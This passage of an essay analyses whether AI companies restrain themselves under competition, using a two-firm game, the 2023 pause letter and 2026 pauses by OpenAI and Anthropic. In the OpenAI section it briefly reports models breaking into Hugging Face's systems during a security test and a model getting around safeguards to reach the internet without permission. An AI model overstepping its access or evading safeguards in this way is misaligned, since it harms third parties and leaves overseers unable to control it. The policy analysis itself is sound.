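All this makes cloning a poor precedent for stopping AI as a whole, but Wei proposed banning only conscious machines, much as cloning law forbids one product and leaves the rest of biotechnology alone. Companies would lose little business under such a ban if they could build everything their customers want without making it conscious. But if consciousness emerges as systems become more capable, the ban would limit what they can sell and give them a strong reason to fight it. Even then, they could sell the appearance of consciousness. In 2017 Microsoft's companion chatbot XiaoIce was already giving users the feeling of talking to a living person, according to the journal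 *科技导报* (2017).

### Curiosity, rivalry and profit

Wei's traffic-light designer goes ahead because the idea is new, and Lin wants to go ahead because other countries will. Neither reason depends on profit, and Jiang's own examples, the American and Chinese atomic bombs, were state projects. An agreement between countries could remove Lin's reason for continuing, but the designer would still be curious, and only a prohibition or the loss of funding would stop the work.

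The panel had discussed profit earlier, while comparing AI in China with AI in other countries. Wei said that the Go program AlphaGo, which had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie that May, had modest research value but high commercial value. Chinese companies grasped its importance only after it succeeded, and then set up AI research departments one after another. *科技导报* likewise reported that large technology companies around the world had sped up their AI plans after AlphaGo beat the Korean player Lee Sedol in 2016.

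Wei was complaining that Chinese researchers rushed to each new foreign idea and then abandoned it, and he wanted them to do more original work. His remark is still the best support in the debate for the claim that financial returns determine what gets built, because by his account companies put money into something he did not find very valuable as a scientist. It also shows companies reacting to another company's success. He did not say that they neglected safety, or that any of them wanted to slow down and could not.

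In his lecture, Wei listed unequal ownership first among AI's social risks because people who own the technology can extract huge profits from those who do not. This concerns who gains from AI, not whether its owners would ever hold back.

The driverless car was a good opportunity to ask about profit. A manufacturer that must pay for crashes has a financial reason not to sell a car that relies on a website to detect a red light. If nobody has to pay, the victim bears the loss and the manufacturer keeps its revenue. Jiang questioned Wei only about researchers, and the companies that would sell the cars did not come up.

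Si Lu, a personnel manager at a maker of electrical equipment, said from the audience that robot arms had helped to cut one workshop at the company's solar-panel factory in Hangzhou from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, Si said, but workers had become less careful and often missed defects. Si felt torn about the change and wondered how far it would go. Wei called such changes a pain that industry might have to bear. Jiang feared that people without work might spend their unlimited time accumulating grievances. Neither of them asked whether the company could realistically have delayed automating.

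## AI companies since 2023: has anyone held back?

If the argument reconstructed from Jiang's remarks is right, commercial pressure should overcome voluntary restraint among AI companies. Jiang is not known to have made this prediction or commented on the events below. The companies' decisions since 2023 provide several tests of the prediction.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each company does overall, with A's result first.

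| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to escape than the situation implied by Lin's 50% risk, because here each company would rather continue even if it were certain that the other had paused.

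If a company that continues faces a penalty of 2, it gets 2 when the other pauses and −1 when the other continues. A company that pauses still gets 3 or 0 in those cases, so each company does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, so a law only has to set a penalty larger than what a company gains by continuing instead of pausing.

Even without a law, real conditions can change how much a company gains or loses by pausing. A company with a long lead loses less. Having to pay for accidents makes continuing less attractive, and customers or recruits who prefer a careful company make pausing more attractive. Debt makes pausing riskier, since a company that must soon repay its lenders may not survive a delay.

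Companies also make this choice more than once. Suppose each pauses for as long as the other does, but resumes for good once the other breaks the pause. If there is always an even chance of another round, keeping the pause is worth 6 points on average and breaking it is worth 5. Two selfish companies could then keep a pause going by themselves, but only if each can see what the other is doing and neither can win the whole race by cheating once.

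### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

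No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government ordered one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but that it was still building on GPT-4.

That September, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told *The Guardian* that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom" and that no company could pause alone. His account, which draws on conversations with executives, matches the two-firm game. But it is second-hand, and an executive talking to a campaigner has a reason to say he agrees but cannot act. Some people in the industry openly rejected the letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,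 said he disagreed with its premise. A company run by people who shared his view would have carried on even without a competitor, so the letter's failure fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it.

Zeng Yi (曾毅), an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among the Chinese signatories. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction because people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses. Like Jiang's fear, Zeng's does not depend on who owns the technology.

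Better evidence came from inside the companies in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* states that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories said the world lacks the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create those tools, but did not ask their employers to pause.

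### OpenAI stops after a break-in

OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026. The month before, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level OpenAI's safety framework classes as critical.

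OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

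No law required any of this, so it counts as voluntary restraint. But the incidents had made continuing more expensive, because a company whose models break into other people's computers risks being sued and losing customers. That risk works like part of the penalty in the game. Holding back only after an accident is also too late to prevent the danger Jiang feared most.

### Everyone agrees to slow down

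On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse.

Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had taken the opposite side two days earlier. Nvidia sells the processors that others use to train their models, so it has more to lose than most from a slowdown. Parekh summed up the official reaction in Washington and Beijing as "pass". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman as saying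 that more attention to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers.

The game predicts these calls for a pause. Each company prefers 3 to 1, so each has reason to say that everyone should pause, and it gives up nothing by saying so. Agreeing on terms and keeping to them is the hard part. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warned that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to get all the leading developers to slow down in the same way.

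### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic then provided the best counterexample to the prediction. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to guard the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

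The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists paused launches among the company's voluntary safety practices. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models.

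*刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a report on the Chinese site ifeng (凤凰网), called Anthropic's delay in training a new model a costly decision for a company that had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier and was competing with OpenAI and Google for the technical lead. It added that Anthropic would wait longer if the safety work was not good enough by January.

If the prediction is that no company will slow down until something forces it to, Anthropic's delay, if real, refutes it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and they may be able to settle the question. Customers have lost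 nothing so far, since the models already on sale remain available.

### How much time the delay gains

A weaker version of the prediction, that companies will hold back but not by enough to matter, is easier to defend. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tested this with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

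Anthropic has put off a training run but has not stopped research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have found by then.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how the wait would affect the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The table also shows the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, which would be 60 to 90 days at first.

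| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
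| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They compare their results with Amodei's goal of an extra year or two, which he had written in September could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that the 14-day wait provides about a tenth of a year.

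These figures all come from one model, so the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is large. They also measure only how long a danger is postponed. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, and if that work succeeds, the next model could be much safer even if it is delayed by only three days. According to 凤凰网, the company says it has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

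The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is wrong. After the first essay, he compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver has to stop.

### Why not stop?

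Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

None of these reasons is about money. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put the reasoning into numbers. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if their company gets there quickly, but only a 60% chance if another does. By their estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, so even a company that cared nothing for profit would continue. The weak point is that the two figures are the leaders' own estimates, and every developer can believe it is the most careful even though at most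 one can be right.

Amodei also says competition need not work against safety. He calls the race to the bottom very real, but says a "race to the top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the game, this raises the reward for pausing.

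He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards superintelligence and a race to be responsible, and that the second does not make up for the first if even the most responsible company is not nearly careful enough.

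### Investors and revenue

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He says the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

The company's share price is limited evidence of whether investors punish restraint. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay. They rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, as Parekh noted in December, citing Reuters. But that covers only a few hours of trading, and shareholders may have been calm because they, too, expected the delay to make hardly any difference.

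Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its management therefore has more freedom to slow down than an ordinary company's management does, but the company could still lose customers by doing so.

In September, OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Curry (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that this could leave more room for Anthropic's own sale, which went ahead in November. OpenAI's caution may have helped a competitor raise money. That kind of loss is supposed to deter companies from holding back, but OpenAI accepted it.

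The media scholar Dave Karpf is more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company, Anthropic, was winning it. At the time, Anthropic was preparing its share sale and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader does gain if everyone slows down and keeps their places, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's motives. But the delay in November applied only to Anthropic and gave its rivals six weeks to catch up.

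A six-week delay is still shorter than the few months that, according to Amodei, usually separate the American companies. He says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic can therefore delay for six weeks without losing its position, and nobody has yet seen what it would do if safety required a two-year delay.

### Asking for a penalty

In the two-firm game, both companies would vote for the penalty, since it raises each one's result from 1 to 3. The leading developers are now asking for something similar. Amodei wants a law letting the government block the training or release of a model that is too dangerous. On the same day as his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin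 (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two men still defend commercial competition, crediting it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

The American government has already shown that it can stop sales. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The government forced these changes, so they aren't evidence of whether companies restrain themselves, but they make a legal penalty more believable.

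An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead.
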